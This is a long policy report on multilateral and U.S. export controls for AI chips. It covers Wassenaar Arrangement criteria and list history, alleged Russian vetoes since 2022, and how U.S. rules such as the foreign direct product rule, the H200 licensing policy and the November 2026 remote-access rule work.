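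An AI chip must first meet the military test. A government can argue that such chips help to design weapons, analyse surveillance images and develop autonomous drones. A sceptical delegation can reply that the same chips run chatbots and recommend films, so they are a general input to the economy rather than a key element of a weapon. A government can make its case more easily for a specialised product with few civilian buyers.

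Foreign availability depends heavily on the threshold. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of about 12,800 by its reported specifications, more than twice the U.S. and EU thresholds. An entry at either level would cover chips that China already makes. Supporters of the entry would have to argue that Chinese companies cannot make enough of these chips, or that the chips are worse in ways TPP does not measure.

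The measuring machines discussed in 2009 raised a similar problem. Countries outside the Arrangement already made the machines, but industry representatives said these countries did not make good probes, the parts that touch the object being measured. The representatives argued that members should control probes too, because a buyer could otherwise fit an imported probe to a local machine. Applied to AI, the same argument favors controlling finished chips and also high-bandwidth memory and chip-making equipment, where Chinese suppliers are further behind.

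Effective control is also difficult. In *Dual-Use Technologies and Export Control in the Post-Cold War Era* (1994), the National Academies concluded that how well a technology can be controlled depends strongly on its nature, its availability on world markets, and how organisations use and distribute it. AI chips come from few designers and even fewer advanced foundries, which makes them easier for governments to control. But they are small and valuable and pass through resellers and server makers in many countries. Customers can also use them over the internet without importing anything. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded to both problems in November 2026, with limits on remote access and a licence requirement for five countries where it saw a higher risk of diversion. These measures suggest that an ordinary list entry would control only part of the trade.

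A modern AI chip meets the criterion of a clear specification most easily, because an exporter can calculate TPP from a datasheet. Earlier attempts at a definition were less successful. In 2008 a working group under an American chair reviewed the Wassenaar entries on neural network circuits and neural computers. The group recognised that the shift to digital technology had affected these entries, but it could not agree on new text and invited members to submit proposals. The 2022 list still contained the undefined entry for neural network integrated circuits.

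Overlap with other export-control regimes should not be much of an obstacle to a proposal on AI chips. The nuclear, missile and chemical-biological regimes have no general entry for these chips, and Wassenaar's criteria allow overlap if members need additional coverage or if their concerns differ from those of the other regime.

Even if members agreed on an AI-chip entry, the criteria would make it hard to put the chip on the Sensitive List, because under a note, "general commercially applied materials or components should not be included." If the chip stayed off that list, members would have no duty to report individual refusals or approvals to one another.

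Members have been more willing to control specialised chip-making technology. In December 2019 they agreed to control software for designing the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography and technology for finishing wafers for 5-nanometre production, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Regulations Revised to Add Emerging Technologies*. In December 2021 they added two unusual semiconductor materials and design software for chips with gate-all-around transistors, a new structure for the most advanced processes, according to the same firm's *Export Controls Established on Four Emerging and Foundational Technologies*. These items fit the criteria better than data-centre processors because they have far fewer sellers and civilian users.

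### What section 1758 requires of the U.S. government

U.S. law requires the executive branch to propose some technologies to the multilateral regimes for control. Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets up a process for identifying "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to U.S. national security. Officials must allow public comment and consider the technology's development abroad, the effect of controls on its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread. Two of these considerations overlap with Wassenaar's criteria.

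Once the government has identified a technology, the Secretary of Commerce must establish appropriate controls, which can take effect before any other country agrees. The Secretary of State, after consulting Commerce and Defense, must propose adding the technology to the lists of the relevant multilateral regimes. The statute sets no deadline for the proposal.

If a regime does not add the technology within three years of the proposal, the head of the relevant agency "may determine whether national security concerns warrant the continuation of unilateral export controls". The clause does not require this reassessment, and the U.S. control stays in place after three years unless the government chooses to remove it. Under Wassenaar's calendar, a proposal submitted in February 2027 could come before the Plenary three times in that period, in December 2027, 2028 and 2029.

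The duty applies only to technologies that the government has identified under section 1758. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* describes the 2018 Act as giving the President broad authority over dual-use exports. An administration can use that authority to control a chip without going through section 1758, and it then has no duty to propose the control. Even when the duty applies, it is hard for outsiders to know when the three years began, because proposals are confidential.

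The U.S. government has also used section 1758 in the opposite order, imposing controls after Wassenaar's members had agreed to them. In August 2022, BIS added four technologies that the members had already accepted the previous December, so the three-year clause was not needed. BIS's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) nevertheless connects these technologies to section 1758.

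### How members kept raising the computer-speed limit

The Arrangement's limit on computer speed is the closest precedent for an AI-chip threshold, and members have revised it many times. The limit was originally set in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, it had reached 190,000 MTOPS by the time members replaced that unit in December 2005.

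The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* describes the dispute in Washington before that change. Computer makers said the restrictions only hurt American business and that MTOPS no longer reflected how computers worked. Critics of the successive relaxations replied that the government had not sufficiently explained how these would affect national security.

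The industry had a strong practical argument against keeping the old limit. In *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study from the mid-1990s, Goodman and colleagues looked for a range of workable thresholds, above the speed of computers sold too widely for governments to control and below the speed needed for important military applications. As mass-market computers improved, the bottom of that range rose. A government that kept the old limit would spend its time licensing ordinary office and university machines.

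The limit on the new measure, adjusted peak performance (APP), was initially 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT). Members raised the limit from 3 to 8 WT in December 2013, and the Bureau of Industry and Security brought the change into U.S. law the next year. The limit reached 29 WT in 2017 and 70 WT in 2021. It rose in occasional jumps, doubling on average about every two and a half years from 2005 to 2021.

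Faster hardware gave members a technical reason for each increase, and exporters had an obvious interest in higher limits. The public record does not include the delegates' arguments, but the 2008 cable supports this reading. According to the cable, the United States itself proposed removing outdated software and computers that year, and the other members agreed. A delegation also has little reason to oppose a higher limit, because its companies gain sales and, if foreign buyers can already get similar computers elsewhere, its armed forces lose almost no protection. With an AI-chip entry, members would instead lose sales now in return for a security benefit that some of them doubt.

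BakerHostetler's *US Department of Commerce Updates the Commerce Control List* (2023) summarises the February 2023 rule that brought the increase to 70 WT into U.S. law. With this rule, BIS relaxed the shared limit on computers only four months after introducing its own control on AI chips, the processors it cared about most.

### How members narrowed the intrusion-software entry

At the December 2013 Plenary, members agreed to control two kinds of surveillance technology. One entry covered systems for monitoring internet traffic. The other, which Britain had proposed, concerned "intrusion software", meaning programs that avoid detection or defeat a device's protections to extract data, change it or run instructions supplied from outside. Reports that authoritarian governments had used European spyware against dissidents had put pressure on European governments to act.

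The entry controlled the systems used to create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing such software, but not the software itself. Its drafters seem to have wanted to restrict the companies that sold complete spyware packages without restricting every malicious file that crossed a border.

Security researchers objected mostly to the part on technology. For example, a researcher in Canada who finds a flaw in a phone might send its American manufacturer a detailed method for exploiting it, so that engineers can reproduce and fix it. That method could count as technology for developing intrusion software. If the researcher needed a licence to send it, the phone's users would stay exposed while officials processed the application. Companies that investigate attacks also worried that they might need licences to share technical details among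 their own staff in different countries.

The EU put the entry into law at the end of 2014. BIS adopted many of the other 2013 changes in the summer of 2014 but held back the cybersecurity entries for a separate rule. Its May 2015 proposal for that rule drew more than 250 comments. Inside Cybersecurity's *Commerce Dept.'s security bureau finalizes rule covering export controls* describes "substantial pushback" over the proposal's scope and licensing burdens. According to NTI, the U.S. government had accepted by March 2016 that members needed to renegotiate the text.

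The first attempt, in 2016, left the main problems unsolved. In December 2017 members narrowed the wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control". They also exempted "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the technology controls. The 2022 Wassenaar list keeps both the entry and these exemptions. The United States issued its rule in October 2021, almost eight years after agreeing to the original text.

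The researchers objected mainly to the 2013 wording, which covered work that governments wanted to encourage, and specialists could show governments concrete examples. The U.S. comment process then turned these objections into a diplomatic problem, because the United States, a member with a very large software industry, would not implement the entry as written. Exemptions were probably easier to agree on than deletion, because states that had already implemented the entry could accept them and still control spyware vendors.

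The case also shows the value of consulting widely before a proposal reaches Vienna. Company engineers often attend Experts Group meetings, but the people most affected by this entry included independent researchers and small security teams. Many of them learned how it might affect them only after the members had agreed on it. Fixing the text took four more years because the changes also needed consensus.

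### What outsiders cannot see

Members keep their deliberations "in strict confidence", according to the Arrangement's Secretariat, so they do not publish failed proposals or say which states objected and why. An outsider can see what passed by comparing two editions of the lists, but a rejected chip proposal would not appear in either.

The available accounts sometimes disagree. NTI reports that the 2024 Plenary updated controls on intrusion software and internet surveillance, and that members had failed to reach consensus on quantum computing. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) mentions none of this. It reports new controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and on technology for making metal powders, and a clarification about semiconductor substrates. The chair gives only examples, so the omission does not prove NTI wrong. Comparing the control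 lists from before and after the plenary could show whether members changed the surveillance entries, but not what happened to a quantum proposal.

Researchers therefore depend on officials who are willing to talk. For example, SIPRI cites correspondence with an unnamed national delegate when it discusses contacts between the regimes. Such sources may know a great deal, but they have reasons to present their own government's position favourably.

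Objections can also be dropped during negotiations or raised privately, without outsiders hearing of them. In 2008 Russia, Italy and Germany strongly opposed a British rewrite of the Munitions List entry on naval vessels, then gave way during the negotiations. The published list shows only the agreed text. In 2009 Japan told the Americans in a private meeting that it feared their proposal on composite materials would help China and possibly North Korea. Other delegations might not have known the real reason for Japan's hesitation.

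Once one state has said it will block a text, other governments with commercial doubts about it do not need to object themselves. The number of states that publicly oppose a proposal is therefore a poor guide to how many would reject it. This is a particular problem for AI chips, because no comparable cables have surfaced for the years since 2022, and most of what is known about which states blocked which proposals comes from governments with a stake in the dispute.

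## Why chip proposals have failed since 2022

Wassenaar's members have amended their lists every year since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but they have not added an entry for modern AI chips. They have also left out quantum computers and many of the newer chip-making machines that most members now control under their own national rules. Governments and researchers usually blame Russia for these omissions. The evidence supports that explanation fairly well for the contested items as a group but less well for AI chips, because the public record does not show who proposed a chip entry, when, or who objected.

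### What members did agree

The chair's statement after each Plenary gives examples of the changes.

| Plenary | New controls | Changes to existing entries |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Supersonic flight technology; rim-driven motors for submarines | High-performance computers, some lasers, equipment for jamming satellite navigation |
| 2023 | Equipment for making certain electronic components | High-performance electronics, sonar, encryption |
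| 2024 | Sub-orbital spacecraft; technology for making metal powders for 3D printing | Directed-energy weapons, semiconductor substrates |
| 2025 | None mentioned | Lasers, cameras, ceramic composites; some sensors removed |

Some of these changes covered technologies close to the contested ones. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) reports an update to the controls on high-performance computers. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023) reports a new control on production equipment for electronics but does not identify the components. In 2024 members agreed to control the know-how for making 3D-printing powders, but the EU later had to add metal 3D printers to its own control list without the members' agreement.

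The Wassenaar Arrangement's statement for 2025 is the first of the four to mention no new controls, only updates, clarifications and removals. Members may still have added a minor control that the chair left out. As of 5 December 2026, the Arrangement had not published the outcome of that month's Plenary.

### What did not pass

According to SIPRI, members have failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022. They discussed quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), and some governments then controlled these technologies on their own.

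In 2025 the European Commission added items to the EU's control list that member states had accepted as commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", but that the Arrangement had not listed. These entries, known as the 500 series, have a 5 as the first digit after the letter in their codes. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List* (2025) says they include machines for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, etching and deposition equipment, EUV masks, specialised electron microscopes and quantum computers. The Brussels Times reports that the next update covered equipment for developing and inspecting EUV masks and for cleaning single wafers. The chair's statement for 2025 mentions no such equipment, so these items probably lacked consensus too.

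The entry on quantum computers is the clearest evidence of a shared draft. Nguyen (2025) found that the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Finland had announced virtually identical controls on quantum computers with up to 2,000 quantum bits. The largest quantum processor at the end of 2023 had 1,121. It is very unlikely that eight governments independently chose the same figure, so far above the size of any existing machine. They may have drafted it at Wassenaar meetings, though they also meet elsewhere.

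There is less evidence about AI chips. The EU's chip entry, 3A501.a.16, belongs to the 500 series, so Wassenaar's members had probably discussed some version of it. But the EU's threshold is higher than the American one, and it is not publicly known which figure, if either, a delegation proposed in Vienna.

The United States was not obliged to propose its October 2022 chip controls to Wassenaar. Wolf (2023), in *Prepared Remarks of Kevin Wolf*, testimony to a Senate committee by a former senior export-control official, explained that BIS had issued the rule without relying on section 1758 so that it would not have to seek public comments first. This also avoided the statutory duty to propose the control to Wassenaar. American officials could still have proposed it voluntarily, but the lack of a Wassenaar entry is not in itself evidence that someone vetoed one.

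### How strong the evidence against Russia is

The chairs' statements are the Arrangement's own official record, and they mention neither a veto nor a failed proposal.

The European Commission made the most direct official accusation against Russia in its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), which says that the export-control regimes made few changes in 2024 because they had trouble reaching agreement "as a result of the behaviour of Russia". The EU is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, so the Commission presumably relies on what its member states report. The statement also covers several regimes and does not connect Russia to any particular item.

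Twenty months earlier, the European Commission had been more cautious, writing in its *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) that "it is reported" that Russia had blocked important controls on emerging technologies in Wassenaar. The footnote cites only testimony by Wolf, who was no longer in government. He had inferred from the small number of list changes in 2022 that Russia "appears to be blocking" most allied proposals. Later in the paper, the Commission dropped the qualification and referred to a blockage by "certain members, in particular Russia".

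Other accounts add less independent support than one would expect from their number. A 2025 briefing from the European Parliament's research service attributes the blockage to Russia, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). The briefing is a secondary source and takes some of its argument from the white paper. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, a law firm's summary, also refers readers to the white paper. Holland High Tech, drawing on a Financial Times report, says Wassenaar has long been at an impasse because Russia repeatedly vetoes new technologies. That overstates the problem, since members adopted new controls in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

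Ministers' statements are better evidence of what governments wanted than of who stopped them. In Bloomberg Law's *Dutch Unveil a Measure That Curbs Exports of Quantum Technology* (2024), the Dutch trade minister, Reinette Klever, gives national security as the main reason for the new controls. The Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Export controls on critical new technologies to be strengthened* (2025) reports that all EU states signed a joint declaration on the additional items and that the EU informed Wassenaar's members of it on 21 and 22 May 2025. This is good primary evidence that the EU states supported the controls and told the other members, including Russia, about them.

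SIPRI's researchers are probably the best-informed outsiders, since they correspond with national delegates. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, from its 2026 yearbook, attributes the failure of several additions to "a Russian veto" but reports that the regimes kept making incremental updates. This fits the published lists better than the accounts of a complete impasse do. None of these sources cites a record of Russia objecting to a particular chip text. The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026) describes the missing items without identifying anyone responsible, and refers only to "delays in decision making".

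### Whether Russia is the only cause

The timing supports blaming Russia for the failures. Russia had a veto long before 2022, yet members agreed to control technology for 5-nanometre chips in 2019 and design software for the newest transistors in December 2021, two months before Russia invaded Ukraine. They agreed on the software control without a plenary meeting, because the pandemic prevented any between 2019 and 2022. The pandemic's disruption therefore does not easily explain why the most important chip proposals failed afterwards.

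Russia may be protecting its own supply of foreign components as well as obstructing its opponents. The European Commission counts 39 members in the coalition that restricts technology exports to Russia. Five Wassenaar members, India, Türkiye, Mexico, Argentina and South Africa, are not among them. A new Wassenaar entry would commit these five, at least politically, to control the item. WorldECR names Türkiye among the countries through which foreign components reach Russia.

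Slow procedure is a weaker explanation than it was in 2023. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says members could take up to three years to add a technology, and Wolf called the process "notoriously slow" even when members broadly agreed. If a delegation had proposed an AI-chip entry in February 2023, the first opportunity after the American rule, three years of ordinary delay would have taken it past the December 2025 Plenary. A chip proposal could therefore have been pending throughout this period without anyone vetoing it. Delay is a less convincing explanation for the contested items as a group, especially since by 2025 more than twenty governments had finished texts ready to put into their own law.

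Disagreement about China was a serious obstacle at first. In early 2023 Wolf reported that most allied officials he met were not convinced that export controls needed a wider purpose, and were quite sceptical of American motives. CSIS found European governments wary of controls that explicitly targeted China, because of the risk to trade and investment. Bora and Rueda (2025) describe resistance from the larger member states as a major obstacle to a coherent policy even within the EU. According to the European Commission's white paper, EU governments did not coordinate their positions before regime meetings.

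A government can support a list entry without agreeing on how to treat China, because it can still approve sales there. By May 2025 all 27 EU states had accepted the additional controls, and all of them except Cyprus are Wassenaar members. Their acceptance is stronger evidence of support than a favourable statement at a Wassenaar meeting would be, because their own exporters now need licences. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Australia, Norway and South Korea have also adopted controls on some of the contested technologies. This brings the total to 33 of the 42 Wassenaar members, though not all of them control every item.

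Commercial interests can favour or discourage a new list entry, and governments with large sales at stake have reason to hesitate. In 2024 EU governments authorised dual-use exports worth €77.6 billion. China was the largest destination under individual and general licences, with 25 per cent of the value authorised under them (roughly €8.5 billion). Equipment for making and testing chips accounted for 9 per cent (roughly €3 billion). These two figures leave out the global licences that large exporters often use.

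However, once some countries have imposed a control, their companies want competitors elsewhere to face it too. CSIS reports that VDMA, which represents more than 3,600 German and European engineering companies, urged Wassenaar's members to implement the proposals they had discussed even if Russia vetoed them. The main Finnish employers' association complained that the difficulty of adding items to Wassenaar's lists had led to a series of uncoordinated national rules. Commercial opposition may have weakened or delayed some proposals, but by 2024 part of European industry preferred common controls to separate national ones.

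Wassenaar's mandate is also an obstacle, mainly to the American argument. In September 2022 the U.S. national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Wolf pointed out that the regimes' mandates do not allow members to consider strategic competition, economic advantage or supply-chain security, and that entries must apply to all countries. A delegation therefore has to justify a chip entry on military grounds alone, which is harder when most of the processor's customers are civilian.

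The United States has also participated less actively recently. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings and curtailed their contacts with foreign governments, according to SIPRI. These restrictions came too late to explain the failures of 2022 to 2024, but they could have affected the 2025 negotiations, since delegations settle much of the technical wording in person.

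Russia's opposition is the most likely reason that the quantum and chip-equipment proposals failed once the allies had settled their own differences. For AI chips, it is one of several possible reasons. Even without Russia, the proposals would have needed the consent of India, Türkiye, South Africa and five other members outside the group of 33. In *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a report for the U.S. Congress, Casey (2023) writes that Wassenaar's members have conflicting security, foreign policy and economic goals, and that some members of Congress doubted Wassenaar's effectiveness soon after its founding.

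### Why members cannot remove or outvote Russia

The Wassenaar Arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member. Creating one, removing Russia directly, or switching to majority voting would each require consensus, so Russia could block any of them. Wolf noted that Russia can block its own removal even while it is invading Ukraine, another member.

International organisations have rarely expelled members. CSIS cited Venezuela's indefinite suspension from the South American trade bloc Mercosur in 2016 as one of few examples. It also warned that trying to exclude Russia might drive other states away, leaving fewer members to apply the lists they already agree on.

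According to CSIS, staying in the Arrangement supports Russia's international status, helps it prevent the Arrangement from being turned against it, and lets it veto proposals that would harm its economic or security interests. The reporting rules also entitle Russia to the notices that members send one another about refused exports of sensitive items. If Russia left, the other 41 members could adopt the contested entries without its consent.

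The other members keep a list that has influence well beyond the group. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel apply similar controls without being members, and India and Türkiye take part in a forum they might not join if it were openly Western. Members can still correct old entries and remove obsolete ones, which they could not do together if the Arrangement collapsed. They can also work on new texts there, even when they cannot adopt them.

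Many governments also need the Arrangement for legal reasons. Wolf explained that most allied export-control laws, with rare exceptions, let governments control only items on a multilateral regime's list, or unlisted items meant for weapons of mass destruction. The EU's 2025 update also depended on the regimes, because the European Commission may amend the EU list this way only to reflect commitments that states have accepted in the regimes or under treaties. If the EU states had left Wassenaar to escape the Russian veto, the Commission would have lost the legal basis it used to bypass that veto.

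## How U.S. chip controls work without agreement abroad

Unlike most allied governments, the U.S. government can add a civilian product to its own control list without waiting for a multilateral regime. Its regulations also apply to goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology. These two powers let it restrict most of the world's supply of AI chips without the agreement of other Wassenaar members. It can also lift restrictions as quickly as it imposes them, and has done so several times since 2025.

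### The statute and the regional-stability ground

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 provides the legal authority for U.S. chip controls. In its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cites section 1753 for the power to regulate exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Section 1754 covers the control list and licences. Section 1762 exempts BIS from the public notice, comment period and delayed effective date that normally apply to U.S. regulations. It also bars the usual type of court challenge to an agency's rule.

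In the Act's statement of policy, Congress said that multilateral controls are the most effective and that unilateral controls work less well on items widely available from foreign sources. The statement guides officials but does not stop them from listing an item.

BIS uses these powers through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the U.S. rules for dual-use exports. Every entry on the U.S. list has one or more reasons for control, which determine which destinations need a licence. Items from the Wassenaar list generally have "national security" as a reason. For the AI-chip entries, 3A090 and 4A090, BIS chose "regional stability", a foreign-policy ground that does not depend on any regime. BIS can therefore change which destinations need a licence for AI chips without changing how it treats the items that Wassenaar's members have agreed on.

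The controls specify destinations by country group. Group A contains members of the export-control regimes and close partners, and group D contains countries of concern. The AI-chip controls use three subgroups of D: D:1 (national security), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (U.S. arms embargoes). China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong, is in all three, and BIS treats Macau like a D:5 destination. Singapore and Taiwan are in none of the three.

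### One chip, several tests

Suppose a company in California designs a chip with the H100's performance, TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and a distributor in Singapore sells it. The chip never enters the United States. The distributor still has to determine whether the chip is subject to the EAR and, if so, whether this sale requires an American licence.

Sending the design files from California to Taiwan is an export of technology from the United States, so the EAR apply, but the regional-stability ground requires no licence because Taiwan is not in a covered group. The EAR also apply automatically to goods in the United States and to American-made goods anywhere. The finished chip fits neither category, so it is harder to tell whether they cover it.

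**The de minimis rule** extends the EAR to some foreign-made goods with American parts. The seller adds up the value of the American parts that would themselves need a licence for the destination and divides it by the value of the whole product. The EAR apply if the result is above 25 per cent for most destinations, or above 10 per cent for a few embargoed countries. For example, a foreign-made server worth $400,000 with $120,000 of such parts is at 30 per cent, so the EAR apply. American design know-how does not count towards the share in a physical product. TSMC's chip contains little or nothing that counts, so this rule alone would not bring it under U.S. control.

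**The foreign direct product rule** covers the chip because of how TSMC makes it. This rule applies the EAR to goods made abroad with specified American technology, software or equipment. It dates from 1959, but BIS made it far more important in 2020, when it used an expanded version to cut Huawei off from foreign foundries. The version for AI chips has two alternative tests of production:

- The chip is the direct product of listed American technology or software, such as the programs that engineers use to lay out its circuits.
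- The plant that made the chip, or a major component of that plant, is itself the direct product of such technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment.

A single essential machine from Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA can satisfy the second test, and every leading foundry has many such machines. The rule also has a destination test, which at first covered only chips bound for particular countries or companies. BIS extended it to the whole world in January 2025, and Morrison Foerster points out that the November 2026 rule keeps that scope. The distributor's chip is therefore subject to the EAR wherever it goes.

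The foreign direct product rule can also apply to Chinese chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that Huawei's Ascend processors had probably been produced in breach of U.S. rules, because their makers had likely used American software or equipment, and that companies anywhere in the world risked penalties for using them. The rule does not cover chips made entirely without the listed American inputs. BIS also has few inspectors abroad, so enforcement relies on foreign companies caring about access to American suppliers, customers and banks.

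Whether a sale needs a licence then depends on **destination and ownership**. Because the chip falls under 3A090.a, a sale to a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country normally needs one. So does a sale in any other country to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. A sale to a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary therefore normally needs a licence, as a sale to its parent would.

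**End-use and end-user controls** depend on what the buyer will do with the chip and who the buyer is. BIS requires licences for certain supercomputers in China, for plants that make advanced chips there, and for various military uses. It also maintains the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which suppliers may not ship specified items without a licence. These controls apply if the seller has "knowledge", which under the EAR includes being aware that a restricted use or user is highly probable, so a distributor cannot avoid them by choosing not to ask.

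**Limits on U.S. persons** apply to people instead of goods. Since October 2022, American citizens, permanent residents and companies have needed a licence to help a plant in China develop or produce advanced chips, even with equipment that is not subject to the EAR. American suppliers pulled engineers out of Chinese plants within days. A year later, BIS exempted most individual Americans who work for companies based in the United States or in close partner countries. An American sales manager in Singapore who sells a finished AI chip does not breach this limit, but an American who services machines at an advanced plant in China might.

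The table shows the results of the tests for different customers of the Singapore distributor. The middle column describes BIS's practice, because until November 2026 the regulations contained a worldwide licence requirement that BIS did not enforce.

| Buyer | In practice before 19 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore company with local customers | No licence | Licence |
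| U.S. cloud company's data centre in Singapore, without large Chinese customers | No licence | No licence, but reporting |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company | Licence, with refusal presumed | Licence, with refusal presumed |
| French data centre renting more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies | No licence, on the usual reading | Licence, reviewed case by case |
| Company in Shenzhen | Licence, with refusal presumed | Licence, with refusal presumed |

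Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has reviewed applications to export chips of this speed to China case by case, but only for exports from the United States. It still presumes refusal if the same chip goes to China from Singapore or Taiwan.

### From the first chip rule to the AI Diffusion Rule

In late August 2022, BIS sent separate letters to Nvidia and AMD telling them that they needed licences to sell their fastest AI chips to China. The general rule followed on 7 October 2022. The Federal Register gives the same date for new controls on chip-making equipment and supercomputers. The AI-chip licence requirement at first covered China, and BIS added Macau a few months later.

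In October 2023 BIS issued three rules: one on chips, one on chip-making equipment and one adding companies to the Entity List, according to the National Law Review's *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules*. The chip rule kept the China-wide licence requirement and was due to take effect on 17 November, according to another notice from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. BIS extended the requirement to Chinese-owned companies everywhere and to about 40 more countries, the latter mainly to stop resellers from sending chips to China through them. In a letter on 23 October, BIS told Nvidia to apply the new requirements to several products immediately, more than three weeks early.

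The next package, on 2 December 2024, dealt mostly with China's ability to make its own chips. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* counts two new foreign direct product rules and 140 additions to the Entity List. One rule covers foreign-made chip-making equipment bound for China, and the other covers goods for certain listed Chinese plants. BIS exempted equipment shipped from certain countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, so those governments could keep control of their own companies' exports.

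On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS released the AI Diffusion Rule. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes a licence requirement for exporting AI chips to any country and a new control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies and partners could import chips fairly freely, while arms-embargoed countries could expect refusal. Most other countries each had an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, and trusted companies had ways to obtain more.

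The tiers divided America's allies. Only 10 of the EU's 27 member states were in the first tier, so a German company could buy chips under easier terms than a Polish or Portuguese one in the same single market. Companies and partner governments protested, and the new administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before exporters had to start complying with most of it.

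Repealing the rule took another 18 months, during which its text stayed in the regulations. Morrison Foerster notes that exporters could not be sure which parts still applied, because some restated older BIS guidance. An allied government that wanted to match American policy in 2025 would have found that the published rules differed from American practice.

### The H20 and the H200

The Trump administration changed its chip policy toward China more often than toward other countries. It made most of these changes without altering the control-list entries.

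| Date | Step | Effect on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Government tells Nvidia that the H20 needs a licence | Stops them |
| July 2025 | Government assures Nvidia that it will license the H20 | Reopens them |
| August 2025 | Nvidia and AMD agree to hand over 15 per cent of revenue from these sales | Sets a price |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that approved Chinese customers can buy the H200 | Allows a much faster chip |
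| January 2026 | BIS replaces presumed refusal with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips | Puts the announcement into law |
| November 2026 | BIS requires licences for large-scale remote access | Restricts renting, leaves the H200 policy in place |

The government reversed course on the H20 in about three months. When it imposed the licence requirement, Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments. By the summer, Nvidia was applying to sell the same chip again. The 15 per cent payment raised another legal problem, because the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging fees for export licence applications.

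The government found another way to collect money on the H200. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, but under the January 2026 policy it must pass through the United States on its way to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports a 25 per cent tariff on eligible chips when they enter. This route also fits the requirement that an American laboratory test samples. Applicants must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or divert foundry capacity from chips for the United States. They must also list remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

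Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives figures released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee on approvals under this policy. By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had requested. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military.

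Far fewer chips arrived at first. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found deliveries still negligible in July, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first ones in August. According to AsiaOne, Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, and about 600,000 H200s are in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to approve large-scale imports. These two figures are hard to reconcile, because even if the quarter's sales covered all the stored chips, Nvidia would have received only $4,000 for each, a small fraction of the H200's price.

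On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it was no longer shipping these chips to China. It gave no reason and did not say whether it would resume. BIS had not withdrawn the licences, and its January policy remained in force. President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, but *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips among the disputes they left unresolved. On 20 November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that no further restrictions were necessary.

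### The rule of 19 November 2026

A company in Beijing that was not allowed to buy AI chips could still rent them from a data centre in Malaysia that had bought them lawfully. BIS had concluded in January 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, and it confirmed this view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

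The best-known example was Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres in South-east Asia. U.S. authorities are investigating whether it diverted chips to China. In November 2026 a scandal over its links with Nvidia led to the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive and put the Commerce Department under pressure to act. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the department as scrambling to show that it was cracking down.

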